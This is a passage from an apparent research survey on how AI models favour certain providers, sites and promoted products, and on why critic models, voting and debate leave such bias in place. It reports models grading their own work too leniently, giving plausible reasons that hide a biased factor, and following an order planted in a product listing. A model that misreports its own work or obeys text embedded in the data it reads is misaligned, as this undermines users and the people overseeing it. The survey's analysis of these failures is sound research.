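Market share does not consistently predict which cloud providers models choose in generated code. Zhang and colleagues compared the two to test a simple version of one possible explanation for provider bias, that models learn from public code in which popular services appear more often. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and appeared in just over 30% of the code, as the explanation predicts, but Microsoft Azure had 23% and appeared in only about 2%.

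Market share alone can't explain that gap, but it is a poor measure of what is in models' training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of Microsoft's customers program in C#, while the prompts asked for Python. Azure may therefore be much rarer in public Python code than in company budgets. In Catal and colleagues' newer test, services from Microsoft and OpenAI together accounted for 17% to 35% of the code in single programs. This doesn't show that Azure has recovered, because the figure includes OpenAI's own services and comes from different scenarios.

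There is better evidence that exposure in training can create a preference. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with descriptions of one language-identification tool. The model's use of that tool rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, then hardly changed, ending at 12.8%. This was still below the 20% that an even split among the five available tools would give, so exposure was only one influence on the choice.

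Shared training data would also explain why different companies' models often have the same habits. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that at least nine of ten models frequently specified the same insecure versions of several popular Python libraries. It attributes this to the large amount of text about older versions, whose flaws people have also had more time to discover. If that is right, switching to another company's model won't solve the problem.

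Training data doesn't seem to determine every choice, though. According to Enterprise DNA, the company Armature ran about 17,000 coding sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and the agents chose Neon for 66% of the database choices, even though its rival Supabase reportedly has three times as many mentions in training data. The three agents also chose different vendors more than half the time. Armature has an interest in the subject because, as Pinggy notes, it sells services to companies that want agents to choose their tools.

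Some choices in Armature's sessions had a plain reason. The agents repeatedly chose Postmark over the email company Mailgun after reading that Mailgun's free plan had a one-day retention limit. A count of providers would include these choices in the skew, although a careful programmer might have made them too.

Models may also favour popular services because they write better code for those services. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that models give more effective help with popular programming languages and frameworks than with less popular ones. If the same holds for email companies, a firm is more likely to get a working script when the model chooses company A, so the model's preference is partly justified, even if it is unfair to company B. Researchers could test this by having the model write the invoice script many times for each of the four companies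 and comparing how often the scripts fail when run.

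## Preference for brands, sources and popular products in recommendations

The four email companies would all serve the firm equally well, but when an agent shops, books hotels or looks up papers, its search results differ in content, in how well they fit the request and in their place on the list. If it mostly picks hotels on Booking.com, that site may have the most suitable hotels. A **source preference** is a tendency to select items from certain websites or services over equally suitable items from others, so researchers can measure it only if they can show that the items were equally suitable.

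Evaluators also need to find the cause of an agent's preference. The model may have learned in training to associate a site with good products, the listing may contain promotional wording, or someone may have paid for the item's placement. A count of the agent's choices would look the same in all three cases.

### Matching items and rotating the list

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for places to stay and 2,536 for academic papers. For each request, the agent wrote a search query, received up to ten real web results, each with a title, an excerpt and an address, and selected those worth showing to the user. It couldn't open the pages.

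A separate language model judged which of the user's requirements each result met. It was given the title and excerpt without the names of websites, so it couldn't favour a site by name. It agreed with human judges about as well as the human judges agreed with each other. The researchers then paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements.

Models also favour certain places in a list, as Blankenstein and colleagues found with tools. To cancel this out, Song and colleagues showed the agent each list in every rotation. A list of three items P, Q and R would appear as PQR, RPQ and QRP, so that each item is in each place once. They could then compare the results for P and Q in each place. P wins a comparison if the agent selected P in that place but did not select Q when Q was there. If it selected both or neither, they tie.

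A site's share of wins would still depend on its opponents, as a football team's does. The researchers therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games, which estimates a rating β for every site at once. When sites s and t meet, the probabilities of a win for s, a win for t and a tie are in the proportions

exp(βₛ) : exp(βₜ) : ν exp((βₛ + βₜ)/2)

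where ν determines how common ties are. The average site has a rating of 0. A site's preference score τ is the difference between how often the agent would select its items and how often it would select the average site's:

τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν exp(β/2))

Suppose a site has exp(β) = 4, and ν = 5. Out of 15 comparisons with the average site, it would win four, lose one and tie ten, so τ = (4 − 1)/15 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Song and colleagues called a site preferred or dispreferred if its rating differed significantly from 0, and neutral if the evidence was too weak to tell.

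Every model preferred some sites and avoided others for all three types of request. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 12 models for some of the most common sites.

| Site | Request | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| Target | Products | 0 | +12 |
| Booking.com | Places to stay | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Places to stay | −21 | −3 |
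| Facebook | Places to stay | −52 | −19 |
| arXiv | Papers | +16 | +34 |
| Medium | Papers | −26 | −5 |

Some of these preferences are sensible. A Facebook post about a hotel may meet the same requirements as a Booking.com page, such as the right city and a pool, but be no help in booking a room. Someone who asks for a paper probably wants the paper itself, which arXiv hosts, more than a Medium blog post about it. The matching can miss these differences because it only covers what the user asked for and what a short excerpt revealed.

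Differences between sites of the same type are harder to justify. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which also takes hotel bookings.

The models largely agreed. Of the 12 most frequent sites (four for each type of request), only Amazon and eBay were preferred by some models and avoided by another, GPT-5.4 nano. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

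### When the better item loses

Song and colleagues next looked at pairs in which one item met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They measured how often the agent selected the worse item, counting only comparisons in which it selected exactly one of the two.

| Site of the worse item | Site of the better item | Worse item selected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
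| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

With neutral sites, the agent still selected the worse item 19% of the time. Some of these cases may be due to errors by the judging model or to requirements that hardly mattered. But this noise should affect the first and last rows about equally, so it can't explain the gap between 68% and 2%. In the first row, rates by model and item type ranged from 48% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on papers to 97% for the same model on products, though the 97% is based on only 39 comparisons.

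Avoidance of dispreferred sites affected choices more than attraction to preferred ones. Most models chose a worse item from a neutral site over a better one from a dispreferred site more often than they chose a worse item from a preferred site over a better one from a neutral site. A shop on a site that models avoid could therefore lose sales to competitors on neutral sites even when its product fits the request better.

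Unlike the choice of company A, these selections are errors that can be seen in a single case. If a user asks for a hotel with a pool and the agent chooses one without a pool when a similar hotel has one, a critic with the request and the search results could find the error.

### Hiding and swapping the site's name

Items from different sites also differ in wording and detail, so the 68% does not measure the effect of the site's name alone. Song and colleagues isolated that effect in two further experiments.

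In one, they showed 11 of the models the same result lists without web addresses and with "the website" in place of every site's name. They then restored this information. Restoring it raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of dispreferred sites by 5.9. For nine of the models, the addresses alone produced over 80% of this change. Hiding the names weakened the preferences but did not remove them, so the agents were probably also responding to the listings themselves. (A Facebook post can be recognizable without its address.)

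The other experiment was a **label swap**, a test that changes only the name on an option. The researchers paired items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from a dispreferred site, then swapped their addresses without changing the text. The agent had to choose one item from each pair, and it saw both the original and swapped versions in both orders. If the address had no effect, each address would receive half of the choices.

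The table gives the percentage of choices that went to whichever item had the preferred site's address.

| Model | Products | Places to stay | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59.6 | 62.0 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.5 | 60.1 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.2 | 55.9 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.9 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.4 | 57.5 | 60.7 |

The share was above 50% in all 36 combinations of model and request type, and significantly so in 33. The agents chose between only two closely matched items, so the address may matter less in a longer and more varied list.

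The swap shows that the name influenced the choice, but a name can carry useful information. A shopper might reasonably prefer a retailer for its easy returns or quick delivery, which the requirements did not cover. The argument for calling the preference a bias is strongest when the agent also passes over an item that fits the request better.

### How training can create a preference

Sites whose items met more of users' requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores. Among each model's 20 most frequent sites, the correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for places to stay and 0.68 for papers. This is surprising because the preference scores come only from comparisons of items that met the same requirements. The models may have learned which sites usually have suitable items and use the site as a shortcut for judging items.

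Song and colleagues tested whether training can produce such a shortcut. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products in which one product met exactly one more requirement than the other. They replaced the real site names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis, and varied how often the better product carried the Kelto name. The better product was always the correct answer, whichever name it carried.

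After training, the models chose between products that met the same requirements:

| Training pairs in which Kelto had the better product | Kelto selected afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 80% | 70–75% |
| 20% | 25–29% |

These ranges span the three models' averages over three pairs of invented names. The method also strengthened an existing preference for Amazon, which the models selected over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time before training. After training in which Amazon had the better product in 80% of pairs, they selected it 78% to 83% of the time.

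This training didn't reward the models for choosing Kelto or Amazon as such. They learned the preference from examples whose answers were all correct, which shows that training for correctness can create a source preference. It is unclear whether commercial models acquired theirs this way, since their training data isn't public.

Judging a listing by its site can be reasonable when information is missing. For example, when a user wanted a shirt for under $50 and neither listing gave a price, the agent chose Walmart's shirt over eBay's, citing "typical Walmart pricing." Adding the same suitable price to both listings in a set of product pairs lowered the preferred site's share of choices for all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. The share was still between 59% and 94%, so missing prices explain only part of the preference.

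A preference for popular products could grow in a similar way. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, analysed the mathematics of recommendation systems that use transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to predict a user's next purchase or click. A transformer gives each past event j a relevance score Zⱼ and converts the scores into weights:

weightⱼ = exp(Zⱼ) / Σ exp(Zₖ)

Because of the exponential, an event gets 2.7 times the weight if its score is higher by 1, and 7.4 times if its score is higher by 2. Han and colleagues argue that small differences in how often products appear in the data can therefore become large differences in how often the system recommends them. If people follow the recommendations and the company retrains the system on their purchases, less popular products can gradually disappear. This is a theoretical result about a simplified recommender,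 and the other parts of a full model could weaken or strengthen the effect. It gives a reason to look for the same pattern in chatbots but doesn't show that they have it.

### A sales claim on a slightly worse product

Promotional wording can also produce **market-driven bias**, where a model favours prominent, popular or heavily promoted options more than their fit to the request justifies. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiasRecBench, a benchmark for measuring this bias. The researchers gave models lists of products, job applicants or research papers, each with one best option, and then added a promotional cue to one of the others.

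The researchers controlled how much better the best option was. Let S be the number of criteria that an option meets. Every other option had to satisfy

0 < S(best option) − S(other option) ≤ ε

With ε = 1, the best job applicant had the right education, experience and skills, while each of the others had only two. The best product met every requirement in the shopper's query, and the others each missed one. For papers, the researchers used scores from human reviewers.

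In the shopping test, the cues included claims of high sales such as "#1 Best Seller" and "Over 100k+ Sold". The table shows how often each model chose the best product.

| Model | No sales claim | Sales claim on a worse product | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 62.5% | −24.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 55.5% | −28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 66.5% | −19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% | 71.0% | −18.5 |

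(Tang and colleagues give the range as 18.5 to 24.5 points, but their own two figures for Gemini 3 Pro differ by 28.5.)

Other cues had less consistent effects. Urgent offers such as "Flash Sale" lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points but hardly affected the other three models. Attributing the worse product to an invented top brand lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 10 points. In the test with research papers, a claim of prestige, such as a connection to Google DeepMind or a Nobel laureate, lowered accuracy by 10 to 38 points.

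Small changes in these results mean little. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on shopping lists without any cue ranged from 72% to 94% across the separate tests, so something other than the cues was varying. The effect of sales claims is more convincing because it was large for all four models.

The option designated as best is not always clearly better than the others. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the shopper wants a stainless steel deep frying pan. DeepSeek-R1 first chose a pan with a three-layer base, which was the designated best answer. When the researchers added "Amazon's Choice" and "Best Seller" to another pan, the model switched to that pan and mentioned the labels in its reasoning. The labels evidently influenced the model, but a person might have chosen the second pan without them, since it was also stainless steel and its name described it as a deep frying pan.

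### Why easy choices hide the bias

Tang and colleagues kept the gap between the best option and the others small because a biased model can still choose correctly when the best option is much better. They demonstrated this by having GPT-4o choose among job applicants. When the best applicant met one more criterion than the others, a false endorsement of a weaker applicant reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%. When the best applicant met two more, accuracy was 98.5% without the endorsement and 99.0% with it.

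A simple model of a choice between two applicants shows how the same bias can fit both results. Let g be the gap in criteria, a the weight of each criterion and b the pull of the endorsement. Suppose that

probability of choosing the better applicant = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × g − b)))

For a gap of one, a = 1.73 gives 85% without an endorsement, and b = 0.71 lowers it to 73.5%. With the same values of a and b, the probabilities for other gaps are:

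| Gap in criteria | No endorsement | Endorsement of the other applicant | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 17 |
| 1 | 85% | 73.5% | 11.5 |
| 2 | 97% | 94% | 3 |

The endorsement biases the model by the same amount in every row, but it barely affects accuracy when the gap is two. An experiment with 200 lists could easily miss a loss of three points. A strongly biased model could therefore pass a test made up of easy choices.

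The bias has the most influence when the options are equally good, but accuracy can't measure it there because neither option is the correct choice. When one option is slightly better, the bias can still change the recommendation, and accuracy falls when it favors the worse option.

### Reasoning does not remove the effect

To test whether reasoning at length keeps a model from being misled by sales claims, Tang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, a model of the same size trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives both models' accuracy on the shopping test.

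| Cue on a worse product | Qwen, before → after | Reasoning model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales claim | 82.5% → 66.5% | 87.5% → 66.5% |
| Order to choose the product | 89.5% → 8.5% | 91.0% → 45.0% |

The reasoning model was much better at resisting a blunt order to choose the product, although it still often obeyed. The sales claim erased its initial advantage, leaving it no more accurate than Qwen. A model can build a plausible argument on high sales because they are weak evidence that a product is good, whereas an order to ignore all other products does not belong in a listing.

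These four models are small, and newer ones have replaced them in the main shopping test. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also reason before they answer, and sales claims reduced their accuracy about as much as GPT-4o's, or more.

### What people see in consumer chatbots

These experiments used models through programming interfaces or on the researchers' own computers. People who want shopping advice mostly use a chatbot's website, which may add its own search system and instructions. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited the responses these users see. In September 2026, the team sent each of 117 real requests for product advice three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, whose AI Overviews answer some queries above the ordinary results. They also sent the requests to the programming interfaces for ChatGPT and Gemini,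 and analysed 1,536 responses in total.

| Among answers that recommended a product | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a first-person pick, such as "my pick" | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Average overlap in products when repeated | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The overlap is the number of products two answers share, divided by the number of different products across both. If each answer listed five products, an overlap of 0.18 would mean they shared about one and a half. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

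ChatGPT therefore presented its advice most confidently but changed it the most. Someone who receives a single firm recommendation cannot tell that the same question might produce a different one an hour later. This variation doesn't rule out bias, since a chatbot could favour Samsung while recommending a different Samsung phone each time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbots favoured particular brands more than their merits justified.

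The sources varied too. For the same request, ChatGPT and Gemini shared an average of only 5.4% of the websites they displayed, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. Through ChatGPT's programming interface, which reveals how many pages the search finds, the search returned an average of 37 pages per answer and the answer cited about three, so a preference for certain sources could affect which pages users see.

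AI Overviews cited Reddit in 35% of the answers that displayed sources, and YouTube in 30%. Song and colleagues' agents avoided both sites when choosing products. These results may be compatible, because Reddit can be useful for reading opinions of a phone even if it is a poor place to buy one. Still, they show that a source preference measured in one task may not hold in another.

Researchers also can't assume that a chatbot's programming interface gives the same advice as its website. On average, the two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12.0% of the websites they displayed, and the two versions of Gemini shared 14.8%. The researchers who compared them couldn't confirm that both versions used the same model, so they don't know what caused the difference. Song and colleagues' measurements are therefore good evidence about models acting as agents, but weaker evidence about what a shopper sees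 on a chatbot's website.

### Paid placement

*Ads in AI chatbots?*, by Wu and colleagues, tested how models handle conflicts between a user's interests and an advertiser's, and found that sponsorship can influence recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated its four experiments with twelve models and found the effect again, although a short instruction from the user removed it in most cases.

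Chatbot recommendations can change what people choose. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 participants chose among eBooks, some of which the researchers had randomly selected to be sponsored. Participants chose the sponsored books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they appeared as sponsored results in an ordinary search. However, when the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of the book, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many kept it. The experiments therefore did not show that the chatbot left people with books they valued less.

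There is less evidence from chatbots in everyday use. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI says that ads in ChatGPT are clearly labeled, appear apart from the response and do not influence it. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found the ads below the response and separate from its text, as OpenAI describes. But an ad's position can't show whether the advertiser's payment changed the answer above it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not test this either.

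Payment can also influence recommendations through the tools an agent uses. Suppose the firm's agent uses a comparison tool to find email companies, and the tool lists company A first because company A pays the tool's operator a commission. If the result isn't labeled as paid, neither the agent nor a critic that reads the same result can tell it from an ordinary one.

Pouryousef and colleagues looked for such ads in tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Of 101,363 openly accessible servers, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of these returned ads when the researchers queried them. These counts are minimums, because the researchers couldn't inspect servers that require a login.

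Few of the 6,499 ads were easy to recognise, and only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label. The researchers also checked whether each ad named the advertiser, explained why it appeared, stated the commercial relationship and stood apart from ordinary results. The tool showed 42.2% of the ads with none of these features and no label, and 64.9% of the links concealed where they led.

The ads often depended on the query. Repeating a query exactly produced two sets of ads with an average overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic reduced the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the purpose, for example by asking to buy something online, reduced it by 0.40.

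Most of the ads whose type the researchers could identify were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if the user buys something. An operator can add such a link to a result it would have listed anyway, so the link alone doesn't prove that money affected the choice. Sponsored items, which operators insert into the results, accounted for only 197 ads on nine servers. Pouryousef and colleagues measured what reached the agents, but not whether the agents recommended the advertised products.

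A sponsored label may itself influence an agent's recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cites work by Allouah and colleagues in which shopping agents responded differently to sponsored labels than to platform endorsements. Labelling an ad therefore does not guarantee that the agent will ignore it.

Tests of correctness are a poor way to detect paid placement. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a chatbot instructed to work advertisements into its answers. Its performance fell by only about 2% on certain benchmarks, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

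## Why a critic lets a skewed recommendation through

A critic that reads the invoice script could approve company A for four reasons. The script works, so this one output contains no fault. The critic is instructed to look for bugs. It sees company A but not the companies the generator passed over. And if the critic is a similar model, it may prefer company A itself. Researchers have measured parts of this in other settings, such as loan decisions and exam questions, but the claim that these four factors keep provider bias in place when a critic reviews code or advice is mostly an inference.

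### One review, two problems

A critic's effect on a bias depends on which drafts it flags and what replaces them. The table shows invented numbers for 1,000 invoice scripts that go through one round of review. In the bug column, 30% of the scripts have a bug. The critic flags 70% of the buggy scripts and, by mistake, 10% of the working ones, and 80% of the rewrites work. In the provider columns, 80% of the scripts use company A, and the reviser has the same provider preferences as the generator. In the last column, the critic flags 10% of the scripts that use A and 30% of those that use a rival.

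| Per 1,000 scripts | Bugs | Provider, flags ignore it | Provider, rivals flagged more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 300 buggy | 800 use A | 800 use A |
| Flagged | 210 buggy, 70 working | 224 use A, 56 a rival | 80 use A, 60 a rival |
| Left alone | 90 buggy | 576 use A | 720 use A |
| After rewriting | 56 of 280 buggy | 224 of 280 use A | 112 of 140 use A |
| Total after review | 146 buggy (14.6%) | 800 use A (80%) | 832 use A (83.2%) |

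Review halves the number of buggy scripts because the critic mostly flags buggy scripts and most of the rewrites work, but neither changes how often scripts use company A. If the critic flags scripts without regard to provider, the flagged scripts use company A as often as the rest do, and so do their replacements. Company A's share would therefore stay at 80% even if the critic flagged every script.

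With uneven flags, let s be company A's share, and let q_A and q_R be the rates at which the critic flags A and its rivals. Then:

change in A's share = s(1 − s)(q_R − q_A) = 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.032

A critic might well flag rivals' code more often if it looks unfamiliar, and models debugging programs do replace some providers more often than others. If the critic instead flagged A 30% of the time and the rivals 10% of the time, A's share would fall only to 76.8%.

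Repeating the loop until the critic accepts every script lowers the share of buggy scripts to 11.2%, but the critic's uneven flags raise A's share to 83.7%. A's share falls only if the critic flags A more often than its rivals or a model with different preferences does the rewrites.

### Sound reasons for a biased decision

A biased decision can come with a reason that would be acceptable on its own. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models screened job candidates, approved loans or admitted students. Another model suggested attributes that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. The researchers measured how the decisions changed, then checked whether the tested model's written reasoning gave the attribute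 as a reason.

When Claude Sonnet 4 handled 2,500 loan applications, an applicant's link to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

A critic that read either answer would find a plausible argument about debt. This is an inference, because Arcuschin and colleagues did not include a critic, and applying their loan results to email companies is another. The hidden biases they list for hiring are also small, roughly three to five points. For many other attributes, the models did mention what had swayed them, and a critic could question that from a single answer. A script, however, usually gives no reason for its choice of provider.

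### A list of faults that leaves out the provider

Xiang and colleagues told their reviewers to look for bugs, incorrect logic, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, and choosing company A as the provider fits none of these categories. A critic with such a list will probably not comment on the provider, but this is an inference from the wording of the prompt. Testing it would require the same critic to review the same scripts with and without a question about providers in its prompt.

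In the closest measured case, a judge answers yes or no to each item on a list, such as whether a text avoids commas. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examines how fairly models apply such lists, not what they overlook. Still, a judge in this format can't report a fault that isn't on the list. A critic asked to find any problem could comment on the provider, but it would still need a reason to do so, and a working script doesn't give it one.

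### A draft without its alternatives

The script names company A but not B, C or D. A critic could think of them unprompted, but the draft gives it other things to work on. Anchoring would have the same effect. Ning and colleagues suspected it in their code reviewers, though they inferred it from test scores and a few cases.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, models kept the existing provider in 98% of responses. This doesn't show that they kept it because alternatives were missing, since the prompts asked for something else, such as a new feature or a translation into Java.

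### Favour for one's own work

A critic may also approve a choice because it would have made the same one. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, that repeatedly criticised and revised their own work. In the translation task, the model listed the errors in its translation and lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one, down to −25. The researchers defined self-bias as the average gap between the model's score and the true one:

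bias = (1/n) Σ (model's scoreᵢ − true scoreᵢ)

A graduate student scored a sample of translations from Yoruba into English. Measured against those scores, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 for first drafts to 14.6 after ten rounds, and Gemini's rose from 9.62 to 17.6. The translations had not measurably improved, although an automatic measure rated them more fluent and easier to understand.

One sentence to be translated was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 first translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". After two revisions, the translation still mentioned rats, and "he added" had become "he elaborated". GPT-4 raised its score for its own translation from −11 to a perfect 0, but the human score stayed at −11.

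Some of this growth could come from the loop's design, which kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Even an unbiased judge makes random errors, and this rule tends to keep the revisions it happens to overrate. Another of the experiments avoids this problem. In it, GPT-4 and Gemini underrated translations by a different system, then overrated their own paraphrases of those translations, although the paraphrases were worse.

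These models are long out of date, but newer ones also judge their own work leniently. Pombal and colleagues had 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether programs would pass particular tests. The researchers knew the true results and calculated, for each judge:

ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 20.2 for GPT-5, and slightly below 1 for two of the others. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, so its ratio compares rare mistakes. Its ratio may also reflect a repeated misreading of the problem more than favouritism. The same may be true of the strict BOBA-Bench reviewers' leniency towards their own work.

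*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated a judge's favouritism towards its own answers from its difficulty in telling which answer is better. The study took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, then replaced it with another model's equally poor answer. On average, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse answers a 39.1% chance of being the better one. That was only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' poor answers, so most of the 39.1% was general confusion. Only about half of the earlier findings that the study re-examined remained statistically significant with this control.

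### A taste that models share

Using a critic from another company solves the problem if models favour only their own output, but not if models from different companies share the same tastes.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used data that Laurito and colleagues had published in 2025 to tell the two apart. Five models had each written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each of these descriptions and one by a person. Żatuchin analysed the share of choices yᵢⱼ that went to generator i's text when model j did the choosing:

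yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the appeal of generator i's text to all models, bⱼ is model j's general preference for model-written text, and eᵢⱼ is noise. The term γ applies only when a model judges its own text, so it measures any additional preference for that text.

Over all three kinds of text, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could easily be zero. The models' shared preference was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, in 77% to 95% of trials, while people chose them 36% of the time. None of the models is newer than 2024. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so he has an interest in the result.

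Żatuchin cites several experiments in which judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points, even when they never saw their own output. But he also cites Wu, Zhong and colleagues, who derived rules for the web content that Gemini, GPT and Claude each favour and found that 79% to 84% of the rules were common to all three. Preferences about web content are closer to the choice of an email company than preferences about prose are, and the overlap fits with the broad agreement on websites among Song and colleagues' agents.

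### Why averaging leaves a shared bias in place

If models' preferences differed at random, a pipeline could cancel them by averaging several opinions. Suppose model i overrates company A by b + eᵢ, where b is the same for every model and eᵢ is a random error that averages zero. The mean of n models is then:

b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

As the number of models, n, grows, the random part of the error shrinks because errors in opposite directions offset each other, but the shared part, b, stays the same.

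Real errors fall between fully shared and fully independent. If every model's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, then:

variance of the mean error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models reduces the typical error (its standard deviation) by 8%, and adding more models can't reduce it by more than 12%. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging three forecasters reduces it by 32%, and averaging a very large crowd reduces it by 55%. Part of the models' correlation may come from surprising events, which make every forecast wrong in the same direction.

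Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem because their answers are known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 such questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some wrong options may just be more plausible than others, but whatever the reason, a critic that chooses the same wrong answer as the generator won't catch the error.

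The more accurate the models were, the more their errors agreed, even if they came from different companies. Sharing a developer added only 2.2 points to a pair's rate of agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. Among 349 open models on another set of questions, sharing a developer added 6.6 points, so the company can matter. But someone who picks the best available model from a rival company as a critic may still get one that makes similar errors.

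### Voting and debate

Pipelines often combine opinions by voting, which can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time. If it answers five times independently, there is a 94.2% chance that most of the answers will be right, so a majority vote improves accuracy. Voting strengthens a preference in the same way. If the model writes five scripts independently and each has an 80% chance of using company A, there is a 94.2% chance that most of them will use company A.

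Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the vote settles on the answer each voter is most likely to give, even if its probability is below one half. They assume that this answer is correct, as it often is in maths, but the proof works equally well if it is merely popular.

They also tested whether debate adds anything to a vote. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and in the debates each copy revised its answer after reading others' answers. The table gives average accuracy, using each model's best of nine set-ups for debate.

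| Model | One answer | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent keeps a tally of support for every option. Suppose an agent's tally is eight for company A and two for its rivals. It then picks A with 80% probability. If its five peers have the same preference, four of them will name A on average. Adding their answers brings the agent's tally for A to 12 out of 15, which is still 80%. Any single debate may drift towards A or away from it, but the expected preference doesn't change. The same thing happened in the provider calculation when rewrites followed the generator's preferences.

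Debate can do worse than that if agents conform to the majority instead of adding up votes in proportion. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrowed a model from the physics of magnets. Let m be the share of agents that choose company A minus the share that choose company B. In each round:

m(next round) = tanh(k × m(this round) + h)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, h is the agents' own preference for A, and k measures how strongly they conform relative to the randomness in their answers. If h = 0.1 and the agents start evenly split, 55% choose A after one round. That share settles at about 60% when conformity is weak (k = 0.5) but climbs to 98% when it is strong (k = 2). The behaviour changes at around k = 1, though the change is gradual in a small group.

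Okawa found the same pattern in real debates. When ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano had to choose stocks, they quickly agreed on portfolios weighted towards the United States if the randomness setting was low, and did so less if it was high. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) likewise reports that the first round of debate among judges significantly amplified most of the biases tested, with little sign of recovery in later rounds.

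### Would a different critic break the pattern?

A developer could reply that not every critic need have these problems. The critic could come from a different model family than the generator, or it could be given the alternatives that the generator rejected.

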